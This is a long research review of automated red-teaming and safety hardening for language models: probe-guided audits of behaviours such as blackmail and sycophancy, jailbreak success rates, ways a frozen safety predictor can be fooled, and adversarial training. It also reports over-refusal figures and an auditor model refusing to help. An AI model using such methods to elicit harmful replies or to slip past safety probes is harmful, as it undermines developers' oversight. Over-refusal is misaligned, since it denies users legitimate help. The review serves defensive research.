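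Steering a model means adding a vector to its hidden states to change its behaviour. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under assumptions they consider realistic, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the steered hidden state. This holds for random steering vectors and for the common kind calculated by subtracting the average hidden state of one group of prompts from that of another. Even if someone designs a vector to make one hidden state match a real prompt's, the match almost surely breaks at the next token.

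Mishra and colleagues also looked for prompts that would reproduce the steered hidden states in three open models. They tried to reconstruct a prompt from those states, and separately placed example exchanges before the original prompt to encourage the same behaviour. Neither method reproduced them. They therefore warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a model is vulnerable to prompts.

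Their proof covers only exact matches. A prompt could still produce a hidden state close enough to have the same effect, or get the same reply through a very different hidden state. The proof also doesn't directly cover shifts that follow a nonlinear probe, which vary from token to token, though the counting argument applies to them.

Real prompts can be just as effective as shifting the hidden states directly. In the experiments by Kirch and colleagues, the strongest ordinary jailbreak for each model had an average success rate of 49.4%, compared with 41.0% for the most effective shift. An attacker therefore only needs to find an input that gets the harmful reply, without reproducing a shifted hidden state. Guided searches over real inputs, such as those by Jao and Lampinen and by Xu and colleagues, score only hidden states that the model can reach.

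## How have predictors been used to find weaknesses?

Jao and Lampinen use a predictor to guide safety audits, in which testers look for situations that make a model behave badly. Some of these situations arise only after several turns of conversation, so a fixed list of prompts can miss them. Testers therefore have to explore the different ways a conversation could go.

### How an automated audit works

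Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the standard tool for automating this work, also called Petri. A tester writes a short instruction, for example to play a patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them. An auditor model then acts as the user and simulates any software the scenario needs, while the target model replies. A judge model scores the finished transcript. The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier turn and try a different message.

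Anthropic has used Petri to assess each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

Early versions of the auditor made little use of rollback. When the target refused, the auditor repeated the request in similar words or applied more pressure, which usually led to more refusals. Anthropic improved this with new instructions, but the auditor still has to decide when to give up on a conversation. Jao and Lampinen give that decision to a separate search procedure, which can use a probe.

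### Giving early turns credit for later ones

Jao and Lampinen treat an audit as a tree of possible conversations. Each node is one message from the auditor and the target's reply, and each alternative next message starts a new branch. A judge gives every node a score r between 0 and 1 for how strongly the target's replies so far show the behaviour under audit.

A turn can score 0 and still be useful to the tester because it leads to a high score later. To credit such turns, they calculate a value V for each node, working backwards from the end of the conversation:

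V = r + 0.9 × (average V of the nodes one turn later)

At the last turn, V equals r. The factor of 0.9, called the discount, reduces the credit for a score with each turn that passes before it appears. The formula is a version of the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to work out how good a situation is from the rewards that follow it.

Suppose the auditor plays the patient who suspects poisoning. The target first suggests talking to a nurse, then calls the symptoms suspicious, and finally agrees that the doctor is a poisoner. With invented scores, the calculation is:

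| Turn | Judge score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1.01 | 0.909 |

The first turn gets a value of about 0.91, even though the reply was harmless.

Suppose the auditor also tried another message after turn 1, and that branch ended at once with a score of 0. The two next nodes have values of 1.01 and 0, which average 0.505, so the value of turn 1 falls to about 0.45. Jao and Lampinen call a probe that learns these averages an Expected Value Probe. They also train a Max Value Probe, whose formula uses the highest next value instead of the average, so turn 1 keeps its value of 0.909.

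Unlike probabilities, these values can exceed 1. A 12-turn conversation that scores 1 on every turn has a starting value of about 7.2. The formula also favours behaviour that persists. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give a starting value of 1.36, while scores of 0, 0 and 0.9 give only 0.73, although the second conversation contains the worst reply.

Jao and Lampinen train a separate linear probe for each behaviour and model size, using squared error, to estimate V from the target's hidden states. The probe's input for each node is the average of the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens of the message and the reply. Because this input includes the target's reply, the probe can detect what the target has just written as well as signs of what may follow.

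*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) provides indirect support for a linear readout of this kind. It reports a direction in the hidden states of Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to achieve its goals. Shifting the hidden states along it towards high value suppressed self-correction. A value probe instead estimates how well the conversation is going for the auditor.

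### What each comparison isolates

The search keeps four conversations open. The auditor proposes two next messages for each, the target answers all eight, and the search continues from the four resulting conversations with the highest predicted values. This method, called beam search, produces 96 replies over 12 turns. Keeping four of eight conversations exploits the probe's errors much less than following its gradient would, and the auditor's messages still read as normal conversation.

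Jao and Lampinen compared this with other ways of running an audit, always with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor.

| Type of audit | How it chooses where to continue | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | The auditor decides and can roll back | Baseline with the same number of tokens |
| Random beam search | Keeps four of the eight branches at random | Against Petri, the effect of the search structure |
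| Probe-guided beam search | Keeps the four with the highest predicted values | Against random choice, the effect of the prediction |
| Judge-guided beam search | Claude Opus 4.8 reads the text and forecasts the behaviour | Against the probe, a capable reader of the text |

They cut off each Petri audit once it had used as many tokens as the corresponding beam search. They counted the auditor's and the target's tokens separately and used the later of the two cut-offs, which slightly favours Petri.

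The tests covered 18 behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), blackmail and disregard for animal welfare. For most of these, the auditor was looking for bad conduct in general rather than the answer to a forbidden request that a jailbreak seeks. The targets were Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The comparison repeated every combination ten times, for 2,700 audits in total.

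### How much comes from the search and how much from the probe

After each audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every node, and the highest score became the audit's result. The table gives averages of these results over the 18 behaviours, with 95% margins between 0.07 and 0.11.

| Type of audit | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, same number of tokens | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
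| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, Expected Value Probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, Max Value Probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Averaged over the three models and both probes, the peak score rises from 0.55 with Petri to 0.81, which is the gain of roughly 50% that Jao and Lampinen report. The gain is about 40% on the two larger models and up to 67% on the smallest.

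Most of the gain comes from the search structure. Random choice averaged 0.73, about two thirds of the way from Petri to the probes, and beat Petri on 14 or 15 of the 18 behaviours for each model. Some of this difference could be an effect of the measure, because two audits that use the same number of tokens can contain different numbers of scored replies, and more replies give more chances of a high score.

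Comparing the probes with random choice avoids that problem, because both produce 96 replies. The gain here is smaller (between 0.06 and 0.10) but consistent. When Jao and Lampinen compared the methods behaviour by behaviour, all six intervals (two probes on three models) excluded zero. Every audit with a probe also used beam search, so the results don't show how much a probe would help Petri's own method.

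A gain this small could partly come from judge errors that the probes learned in training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by training an automated tester on one judge's scores, then using separate detectors to measure its success on goals outside its training. Their system doesn't use hidden states. In one experiment, Jao and Lampinen changed the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, and the probes still beat random choice by 0.11. But two Claude models may make some of the same mistakes, and their paper reports no human labels for the final replies.

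### The probe compared with a judge that reads the text

The probes guided the search about as well as the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, did. The Max Value Probe's average was within 0.04 of the judge's on every model, and none of those differences was statistically clear. The Expected Value Probe's average was 0.05 lower than the judge's on the smallest model and 0.05 higher on the largest.

The probe takes much less computation to run than the judge. The judge reads each of the 96 branches three times, which adds 288 calls to a large model per audit, while the probe needs only one small calculation per branch. But training the probes requires a set of judged conversations for every behaviour, so a tester who plans only a few audits might use less computation overall with the judge.

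The two kinds of probe differed clearly only on the 4-billion-parameter model, where the Max version was ahead by 0.04. Jao and Lampinen suggest several possible reasons why the difference wasn't clear on the other models. With only two next messages per branch, the average and the maximum are often similar. Noise in the judge's scores could hide a difference, or a linear probe may not be able to represent it.

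They tried only one discount, one way of combining tokens and one layer per model. A discount of 0 would be an especially useful comparison because it would train the probe to predict only the current score. Without that comparison, the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from forecasting later turns and how much from recognising the behaviour as it begins.

### Learning from a weaker model's conversations

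A well-behaved model gets few high scores from the judge, so there is little to train a probe on. Jao and Lampinen therefore use conversations from audits of a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. They feed each conversation through the larger model, record its hidden states, and fit a new probe to the original judge scores. The larger model needs its own probe because a probe's weights work only with the hidden states of the model it was fitted to.

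On the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, these probes did as well as probes trained on the models' own conversations, with average differences of about 0.01 or less. On Gemma 4 31B, a model from the next generation, they raised the peak score from 0.68 with random choice to 0.79 and did better than random choice on 15 of the 18 behaviours. That test included neither a Petri audit nor a probe trained on Gemma 4's own conversations. All the models are from the Gemma family, so transfer to a different family is untested.

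A developer could therefore prepare a probe before auditing a new model. But the probe may be learning what a worrying conversation looks like rather than anything specific to the target, because during training the larger model only processes replies that another model wrote. Testers could check this by running the same branches through an unrelated open model and ranking them with a probe on that model's hidden states. If this worked equally well, they could guide the search without access to the target's hidden states.

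In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, raising the network's prediction increased judged success from about 52% to 80% on the model they had trained it on. Most other models showed smaller gains. Predictors with better labels gave better guidance.

### Shortcuts in the training data

Before developing value probes, Jao and Lampinen trained simpler probes on pairs of conversations, one with the bad behaviour and one without. They created the second conversation in four ways and tested each probe on pairs from all four. The table gives typical AUROCs for Gemma 3 4B and 12B.

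| Source of the conversation without the behaviour | AUROC on pairs from the same source | Average AUROC on the other sources |
|---|---|---|
| A reply from another model | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| A new reply under a different system prompt | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| A small edit to the reply | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| A new continuation from an earlier turn | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The two probes with the best scores on their own data did no better than guessing on the rest. Jao and Lampinen think one had learned to recognise the other model's writing style and the second had learned differences in length. A probe trained on an equal mixture of all four kinds of pair averaged 0.72 across the four test sets, though part of that improvement presumably comes from training on examples of every kind.

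Value probes could learn shortcuts too. For example, the judge might give high scores because the scenario mentions blackmail, even if the target does nothing wrong. Jao and Lampinen describe several checks for this, such as removing the behaviour's name before judging, or showing the judge a scenario without any replies, which should score near 0. They don't report the results.

The search itself gives some protection against a probe that responds only to the scenario, since such a probe would raise the predictions for all branches of an audit by about the same amount and leave their order unchanged. The gain over random choice therefore suggests that the probes detect something that differs between branches. Jao and Lampinen haven't tested whether that feature also causes the behaviour, for example by shifting the target's hidden states along the probe's direction.

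### What a peak score shows about ordinary use

A peak score of 0.8 means that the judge gave the highest-scoring reply in the audit 0.8, not that the target misbehaves 80% of the time. If each of an audit's 96 replies had only a 1% chance of a high score, most audits would still contain at least one. Sampling new replies to the same message would show how often the behaviour recurs there, but not how often real users have such conversations.

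*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three quantities that a single maximum can't fully capture. Worst-query risk is the highest success probability among a set of inputs. Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose success probability exceeds a threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply if the model answers every input once. The table applies these definitions to two imaginary models that each receive 1,000 inputs.

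| Measure | Model A: one input at 50%, the rest at 0% | Model B: every input at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50% | 0.1% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aggregate risk | 50% | 63% |

A search for the worst case would make Model A look far more dangerous, even though Model B is more likely to give at least one bad reply. An audit's peak score is closest to the worst-query risk, but it measures how severe one reply is rather than a probability.

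Jones and colleagues also forecast how the success probability of the riskiest input grows with the number of inputs. For rare, high-risk inputs, they find that the negative logarithm of this probability shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. If the riskiest input has a success probability of about 0.01% among 100 inputs and 0.1% among 1,000, the forecast is about 0.6% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. In their tests with harmful requests, forecasts from 900 inputs to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The forecasts also require later inputs to come from the same source as the test inputs. Audits don't meet this condition, because the auditor adapts its messages to the target's replies and the search keeps the most promising branches.

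Other tools report rates or averages instead of a maximum. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often and how strongly a chosen behaviour appears across automatically generated scenarios. The 18 behaviours in the value probe experiments come from its default list. One of its measures, which Anthropic calls the elicitation rate, is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. This rate is easier to interpret than a maximum, but it still depends on which scenarios the tool generates.

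Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, get closer to ordinary use by searching for categories of question, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, instead of individual inputs. A model trained on real user queries writes many examples of a category, the target model answers them, and the category's score is an average over the replies. A high score therefore requires many different questions to cause trouble, not just one unusual wording. In one case, they found that a model was much more likely to predict AI supremacy when users asked about future technology in Chinese and requested a sequential list.

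Artificial scenarios can also distort audit results. Anthropic found that the auditor's messages used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did in a large set of real chats. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), an earlier comparison found Petri transcripts less realistic than matching transcripts from real use in 95% of cases. A target that recognises a test may behave better than usual, making the peak score too low, or play along with an implausible story, making it too high. One method in the same paper made audits more realistic but drew out less concerning behaviour than a baseline with equal compute. Anthropic has since released an add-on for Petri that can run audits with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

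The auditor also limits what a search can find, because the probe can only choose between branches the auditor proposes. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an audit's results can depend on the background material the auditor receives. In the paper's tests for compliance with harmful requests, GPT-5.6 refused to act as the auditor unless it had a real codebase. A low peak score can therefore result from a weak or unwilling auditor rather than a safe target.

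## Can training against a predictor make the model safer?

Guided search finds inputs that get harmful replies, and the developer can then train the model to stop giving those replies. A success predictor can supply the training signal, because it gives each input a score that training can reduce towards 0.

### Hardening as a minimisation

Hardening a model through training means looking for weights that make attacks succeed as rarely as possible:

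minimise over θ: average over x of p_θ(x)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, x for an attack input in the training set, and p_θ(x) for that input's success probability under those weights. The developer can't directly calculate how p changes with the weights, because it depends on randomly sampled text and a judge's verdicts. Xu and colleagues therefore use the predictor's output instead:

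minimise over θ: average over x of (q(h_θ(x)) − 0)²

The hidden states that the model computes for x are h_θ(x), the predictor's estimate is q, and the target is 0. The predictor's own weights stay fixed. Each training step changes the model slightly:

new θ = θ − η × gradient of the loss with respect to θ

The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the step size. Guided search can use the same chain of calculations, but it changes x and keeps θ fixed.

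If the predictor ends in a sigmoid, squared error gives inputs with predictions near 1 little influence on training. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds is 2q²(1 − q), where q is the prediction. That is 0.30 for a prediction of 0.67 but only 0.02 for a prediction of 0.99. Cross-entropy with a target of 0 avoids this because its gradient is q.

Adversarial training goes further than a fixed list of attacks. For every training input, it searches for the version that does the most damage and trains on that version:

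minimise over θ: average over x of [maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′)]

S(x) is the set of allowed versions of x, such as pictures that differ from the original by less than some amount, or rewordings that make the same request. L(θ, x′) is the loss on one version x′, for example the squared prediction above. The inner maximisation searches for attacks, and the outer minimisation is the hardening step.

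Search and training have to alternate. If one wording of the pancake request succeeds 60% of the time and another succeeds 20% of the time, training starts with the 60% wording. Once training has reduced that rate to 10%, the 20% wording is the worst case, and only a new search will find it. A practical search can't cover all of S(x), so it finds a bad input but not necessarily the worst one. A weak search therefore makes a model look more robust than it is.

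Neither minimisation includes harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would do very well on both. Developers can add a penalty to prevent this:

total loss = attack loss + λ × change in replies to harmless requests

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and KL divergence is a common measure of the change. Xu and colleagues describe a loss without this penalty.

### What the fine-tuning test found

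Xu and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 for one pass over 100 samples from their training set of harmful requests, and measured attack success with GPT-4 as the judge. The table includes two attacks that they built without the predictor: optimised pictures from an earlier method, and FigStep, which uses pictures of text. MM-Vet tests general ability on questions about pictures, and higher scores are better.

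| Test | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests with the panda photo | 51.5% | 19.1% | 63% |
| Guided pictures | 79.9% | 16.5% | 79% |
| Pictures from an earlier method | 63.4% | 22.6% | 64% |
| FigStep | 61.6% | 32.8% | 47% |
| MM-Vet score | 19.6 | 18.9 | 4% |

These are large improvements for so little training. The requests in the first three rows were not in the training set, so the model didn't just memorise which ones to refuse. The fall for FigStep suggests that the benefit extends beyond attacks that use the predictor, but this was the smallest fall of the four, and about a third of the replies were still harmful. The 19.1% rate for plain requests is still high if an attacker can try repeatedly.

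Xu and colleagues don't state whether they made new guided pictures for the fine-tuned model or reused the old ones. The results suggest reuse, because the guided pictures did slightly worse than the plain photo after training. An attacker making new pictures could fall back on the plain photo, so the new attack should normally do at least as well. The gap is only 2.6 percentage points, though, and could be noise. If the pictures were reused, the fall from 79.9% to 16.5% shows that known attacks became less effective, but not that new ones would be hard to find.

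GPT-4 also supplied the labels for the predictor, so the model may have learned to avoid replies that GPT-4 flags rather than harmful replies in general.

The first version of the paper reports that fine-tuning the model and adding protective noise to incoming pictures each reduced attack success by more than 60% in the best case. In that version, Xu and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as lowering the predicted success of optimised pictures and compare it to adversarial training. The later version, which contains the results above, omits the noise and presents the fine-tuning as an exploratory test. It doesn't specify whether the 100 training samples used plain or optimised pictures, so it is unclear if this was adversarial training.

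Fine-tuning is done once, while protective noise must be optimised separately for every picture and can't protect text-only requests. Noise has the advantage of leaving the model unchanged, so the predictor is still applied to the model it was trained on. But choosing noise that lowers the predicted attack success is guided search in reverse, so it favours pictures whose risk the predictor underestimates.

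### How a frozen predictor goes stale

Training can lower the predicted attack success by making the model less likely to comply, as intended. It can also change the hidden states so that the prediction falls while the replies stay the same. This is possible because the predictor learned how hidden states relate to attack success in the original model, and the loss does not preserve that relationship.

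Suppose a hidden state contains two features, a and b. Feature a makes the model comply. Feature b has no effect on the reply, but it always equals a in the original model. The true log-odds of success are 2a − 2. The predictor has learned to calculate a + b − 2, which always gives the same result on the original model.

| State of the model | a | b | Predicted success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
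| Before training | 2 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Training lowers both features | 0 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| Training lowers only a | −2 | 2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| Training lowers only b | 2 | −2 | 12% | 88% |

A developer who watches only the predictor sees the same fall from 88% to 12% in every case. The model itself could be very safe or as vulnerable as before.

Which feature moves depends on how easily the model's weights can change each one and on the rest of the loss. A penalty for changing replies can make the problem worse if it also covers the attack inputs, because lowering feature a changes the replies and is penalised, while lowering feature b is not.

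Training a real model can make the predictor wrong in many more ways. One layer can change how it encodes a feature, and later layers can adapt to the new encoding, leaving the replies unchanged. The final layer allows less of this, because the model computes the next token directly from that hidden state. Using predictors at several layers could also help, because training would have to make all of them wrong.

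This argument doesn't show how quickly a predictor becomes unreliable. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the judged replies did become safer over one pass through 100 samples, so at least part of the training signal was useful. They don't report the predictor's output after training, so we can't tell whether the prediction fell much further than the real success rate.

A developer can track this by measuring both at regular intervals on the same held-out inputs. Suppose the average prediction falls from 0.80 to 0.05, while the measured success rate falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The calculation that Wang and colleagues used for reward models then gives the share of the predicted improvement that isn't real:

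1 − (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.6

If this share keeps growing, further training against the same predictor is mostly fitting its errors.

### A loop that refits the predictor

A sounder procedure repeats the guided search as the model changes, refitting the predictor before each new search. The tester also adds some inputs chosen at random and some from attacks that don't use the predictor, because training would otherwise never reach the attacks that the predictor wrongly scores low.

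The tester then samples new replies to every input and has a judge label each reply. Inputs that get harmful replies go into the model's training set. Inputs with high predictions but no harmful replies are useful for refitting the predictor, because they show which of its errors the search exploited.

Next, the developer trains the model on a mix of the confirmed attacks and harmless requests. This stage should be short and end when the predicted and measured success rates start to diverge.

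Training the model against the predictor makes the predictor's training data out of date, because the model now computes different hidden states and gives different replies for the same inputs. A new predictor trained on the old labels would learn how the old model behaved. Recomputing the hidden states takes little compute, but with 1,000 inputs and 20 replies each, updating the labels requires 20,000 new replies and verdicts every round.

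In the two-feature example, suppose training has lowered only b. The new labels show that inputs with a = 2 and b = −2 still succeed 88% of the time. Refitting the predictor on these labels, along with new examples that have other values of a, lets it learn that only a matters. The next round of training then has to lower a.

Refitting the predictor gets harder as the model gets safer, because there are fewer successful attacks to learn from. Judge errors also make up more of the positive labels when real successes are rare, so the predictor could mostly learn to predict the judge's mistakes. People may need to check the replies the judge flags in later rounds.

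The final test should use a judge that supplied no training labels and families of attack that the search never used, since success predictors may transfer poorly to new kinds of attack. The tester also has to rebuild the attacks against the finished model. If the old attacks succeed 5% of the time and the rebuilt ones 40%, the training has mainly blocked particular inputs rather than fixed the weakness behind them. The test should also include harmless requests, because a model can lower every attack success rate by refusing more requests of every kind.

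### Alternatives to a frozen success predictor

Three recent methods use a different training signal, which changes how they are affected by moving hidden states.

| Method | Training signal | Effect of moving hidden states | How it preserves ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen success predictor | Predicted success | The predictor may misread them | No separate term in the described loss |
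| Adaptive regularisation | Harm probe or judge | None on the probe, which reads a frozen copy | Allows more change on low-risk examples |
| Contrastive training | Distances between hidden states | Training measures them again at every step | Keeps harmless hidden states and replies close to the originals |
| Joint training | Judge's score for each reply | None, because the judge reads text | Rewards helpful replies to harmless requests |

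### Adaptive regularisation with a harm probe

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, address a different threat. Instead of sending jailbreaks to a finished model, someone fine-tunes a safety-trained model on new examples, which may teach it to comply with harmful requests. The defence tries to preserve the original safety training while the model learns from the harmless examples. It combines two losses:

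total loss = (1 − β) × imitation loss + β × KL divergence from the original model

The imitation loss is low when the model gives the answers in the new examples a high probability. The KL term is low when it still replies as the original model would. A risk score s between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

β = 0.1 + 0.8s

Imitation gets 90% of the weight for an example with a risk score of 0 but only 10% for one with a score of 1, where the KL term keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

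The score can come from a judge or from a logistic probe that estimates harm from a frozen copy of the original model, using the hidden states at the last prompt token. Training can't push the model to mislead the probe, because the copy's hidden states never change. A harm score also suits this purpose better than it suits predicting jailbreaks, since a harmful example is risky to learn from whether or not the original model would have complied.

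In their main test, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests and their answers, for 20 passes. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this training. The fixed constraint is an earlier method that limits how much fine-tuning can change a reply, mainly in its first few tokens.

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed constraint | Adaptive regularisation |
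|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

The defence kept most of the original safety but didn't make any model safer than it was at the start. Across five safety benchmarks, the average harmful score was 62.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, 8.9% with the fixed constraint and 6.5% with adaptive regularisation. The fixed constraint therefore provided most of the protection without using a risk score.

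The main test also provides little evidence about the adaptive part. All 300 examples were harmful, so a good probe would return a score near 1 almost every time, and β would stay close to 0.9. Distinguishing safe from risky examples matters only when the training data contains both. The results tables also don't show whether the scores came from the probe or the judge, so the results can't be attributed to hidden states alone.

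The measurements have problems too. Goel and colleagues report that, on the same benchmark, the protected Phi-3.5-mini gave harmful replies 1.7% of the time by one measure and 13.3% by another. They name GPT-4 as the test judge in one place and gpt-oss-20b in another. gpt-oss-20b also provides the judge-based risk score during training.

The defence was weaker when the training examples taught the model a new identity as an obedient agent. On Qwen2.5-7B, these examples raised attack success from 3.4% to 22.8%, and adaptive regularisation reduced it only to 16.0%, possibly because such examples can contain harmless requests, which a probe on the prompt would score as low risk.

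### Contrastive training with hard examples

*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) trains directly on the positions of hidden states. Contrastive training moves some hidden states closer together and others further apart. The method changes the hidden states for harmful conversations while keeping those for harmless conversations near their original values.

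Let h be a hidden state in the original model and h′ the hidden state for the same text in the model under training. Let c be the average of the new harmful hidden states in a batch, d a measure of distance, and m a margin. The main losses are

harmful loss = max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m)

harmless loss = max(0, d(h′, h) − d(h′, c) + m)

The harmful loss reaches zero when the new state is at least m closer to c than to its original value. If the new state is 2 units from c and 5 from its original value, and m is 4, the loss is 2 − 5 + 4 = 1. The harmless loss reverses the two distances, so it keeps harmless states near their original values and away from c. A KL penalty also limits changes to the model's harmless replies.

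The training is partly meant to move hidden states, so the model could in principle satisfy the harmful loss without becoming safer, if later layers adapted to the new positions. Simko and colleagues partly address this with hard examples. They insert a small network at a randomly chosen layer and train it to alter the hidden states so that the current model gives harmful replies, then train the defence on those altered states. They periodically retrain the small network as the model changes, which makes this a form of adversarial training inside the model.

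They trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful samples. The table shows the results for an optimised text attack on 80 requests and an embedding attack on 41. An embedding attack changes the vectors that enter the first layer, so it needs white-box access and isn't limited to real tokens. The embedding figures are based on the most harmful result from six versions of the attack for each request. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are two automatic judges. Circuit breakers are an earlier defence that also pushes harmful hidden states away from their original values.

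| Defence | Text attack, HarmBench | Text attack, StrongREJECT | Embedding attack, HarmBench | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 40.0% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| Contrastive training | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Contrastive training with hard examples | 3.8% | 2.5% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

Simko and colleagues highlight a fall in attack success against embedding attacks, from 29% with circuit breakers (not the undefended model) to 5% with their method, as measured by StrongREJECT. Measured by HarmBench, the fall is from 90.2% to 75.6%. They think HarmBench often flags replies whose first words sound compliant even if the rest is nonsense, and they give an example. That would explain much of the gap between the two measures, but people would have to check the replies to establish how much.

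The evidence that the hard examples help is mixed. They reduced successful embedding attacks from five to two out of 41 when scored with StrongREJECT, but increased them from 27 to 31 when scored with HarmBench. The version without hard examples also did slightly better against the text attack.

Changing the attack settings can even reverse which of two defences looks better. With one version of the embedding attack, the success rates measured by StrongREJECT were 2% for circuit breakers and 20% for another defence, RepBend. With a different version, they were 12% and 2%.

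Results on Mistral 7B were weaker, although the contrastive method still did better than circuit breakers. Training the 8-billion-parameter model with hard examples took up to 12 hours on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and much larger models would need far more computation.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

Joint training combines the search and the hardening step by training two language models against each other. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker model to write jailbreaks and a defender model to resist them. GPT-4.1 gives each reply a score A, from 0 to 1, for how far it fulfils the harmful request. The attacker's reward rises with A, while the defender's reward is 1 − A. For harmless requests, the defender gets a reward for being helpful instead.

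The training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

If four replies get rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the successful one has an advantage of 1.73 and the others each have −0.58. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. If all four get the same reward, their advantages are set to zero and the model learns nothing from them.

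Joint training can stall if the attacker never succeeds, because the defender then has nothing to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the attacker on its own first. They then alternate between training the defender and the attacker every ten steps, so the attacks change as the defender improves.

A judge that reads replies doesn't become less accurate when the defender's hidden states change, but the defender can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against one form of this by giving the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are in another script. A success predictor could do some of the judge's work with less compute, but it would need frequent refitting as the defender changes.

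The defender was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the attacker had either 7 or 14 billion parameters.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Trained with the 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| Trained with the 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

These are attack success rates on four fixed collections of prompts. The larger attacker produced a safer defender on all four. In a separate comparison with three runs per condition, starting with an untrained attacker raised the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, though results varied widely between runs.

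The smallest relative improvement was on DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers settled on a narrow set of approaches during training, which may explain why the defender remained vulnerable to others. Two methods for keeping the attackers' wording varied didn't solve this narrowing, because different words can express the same strategy.

Testing on fixed collections also doesn't measure how the finished defender would do against a new attacker trained to beat it. That matters because attackers from the same project that were trained against GPT-4.1 reached success rates of about 90% against it.

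### Checking for refusals of harmless requests

A model over-refuses when it turns down requests it should answer. The most informative test uses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest is a collection of such questions, and WildJailbreak has a harmless section for the same purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues used both, along with the MMLU exam. Their comparison includes two earlier joint-training methods, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, with figures from the AdvGame paper.

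| Model | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | XSTest requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 73.5% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 71.8% |
| GRPO, 7B attacker | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, 14B attacker | 21.2% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 73.3% |

General ability scores can miss over-refusal almost completely. AdvGame had the lowest attack success rate and its MMLU score fell by less than two points, but it refused 18.8% of the XSTest questions, compared with 4.4% for the original model. Xu and colleagues report a small fall in MM-Vet, but their model could still over-refuse because they trained it on harmful requests without a term to preserve harmless replies.

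One set of harmless questions isn't enough to test whether a model refuses too often. The defender trained with the 14B attacker did almost as well as the original on XSTest, but it refused 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 0.8%.

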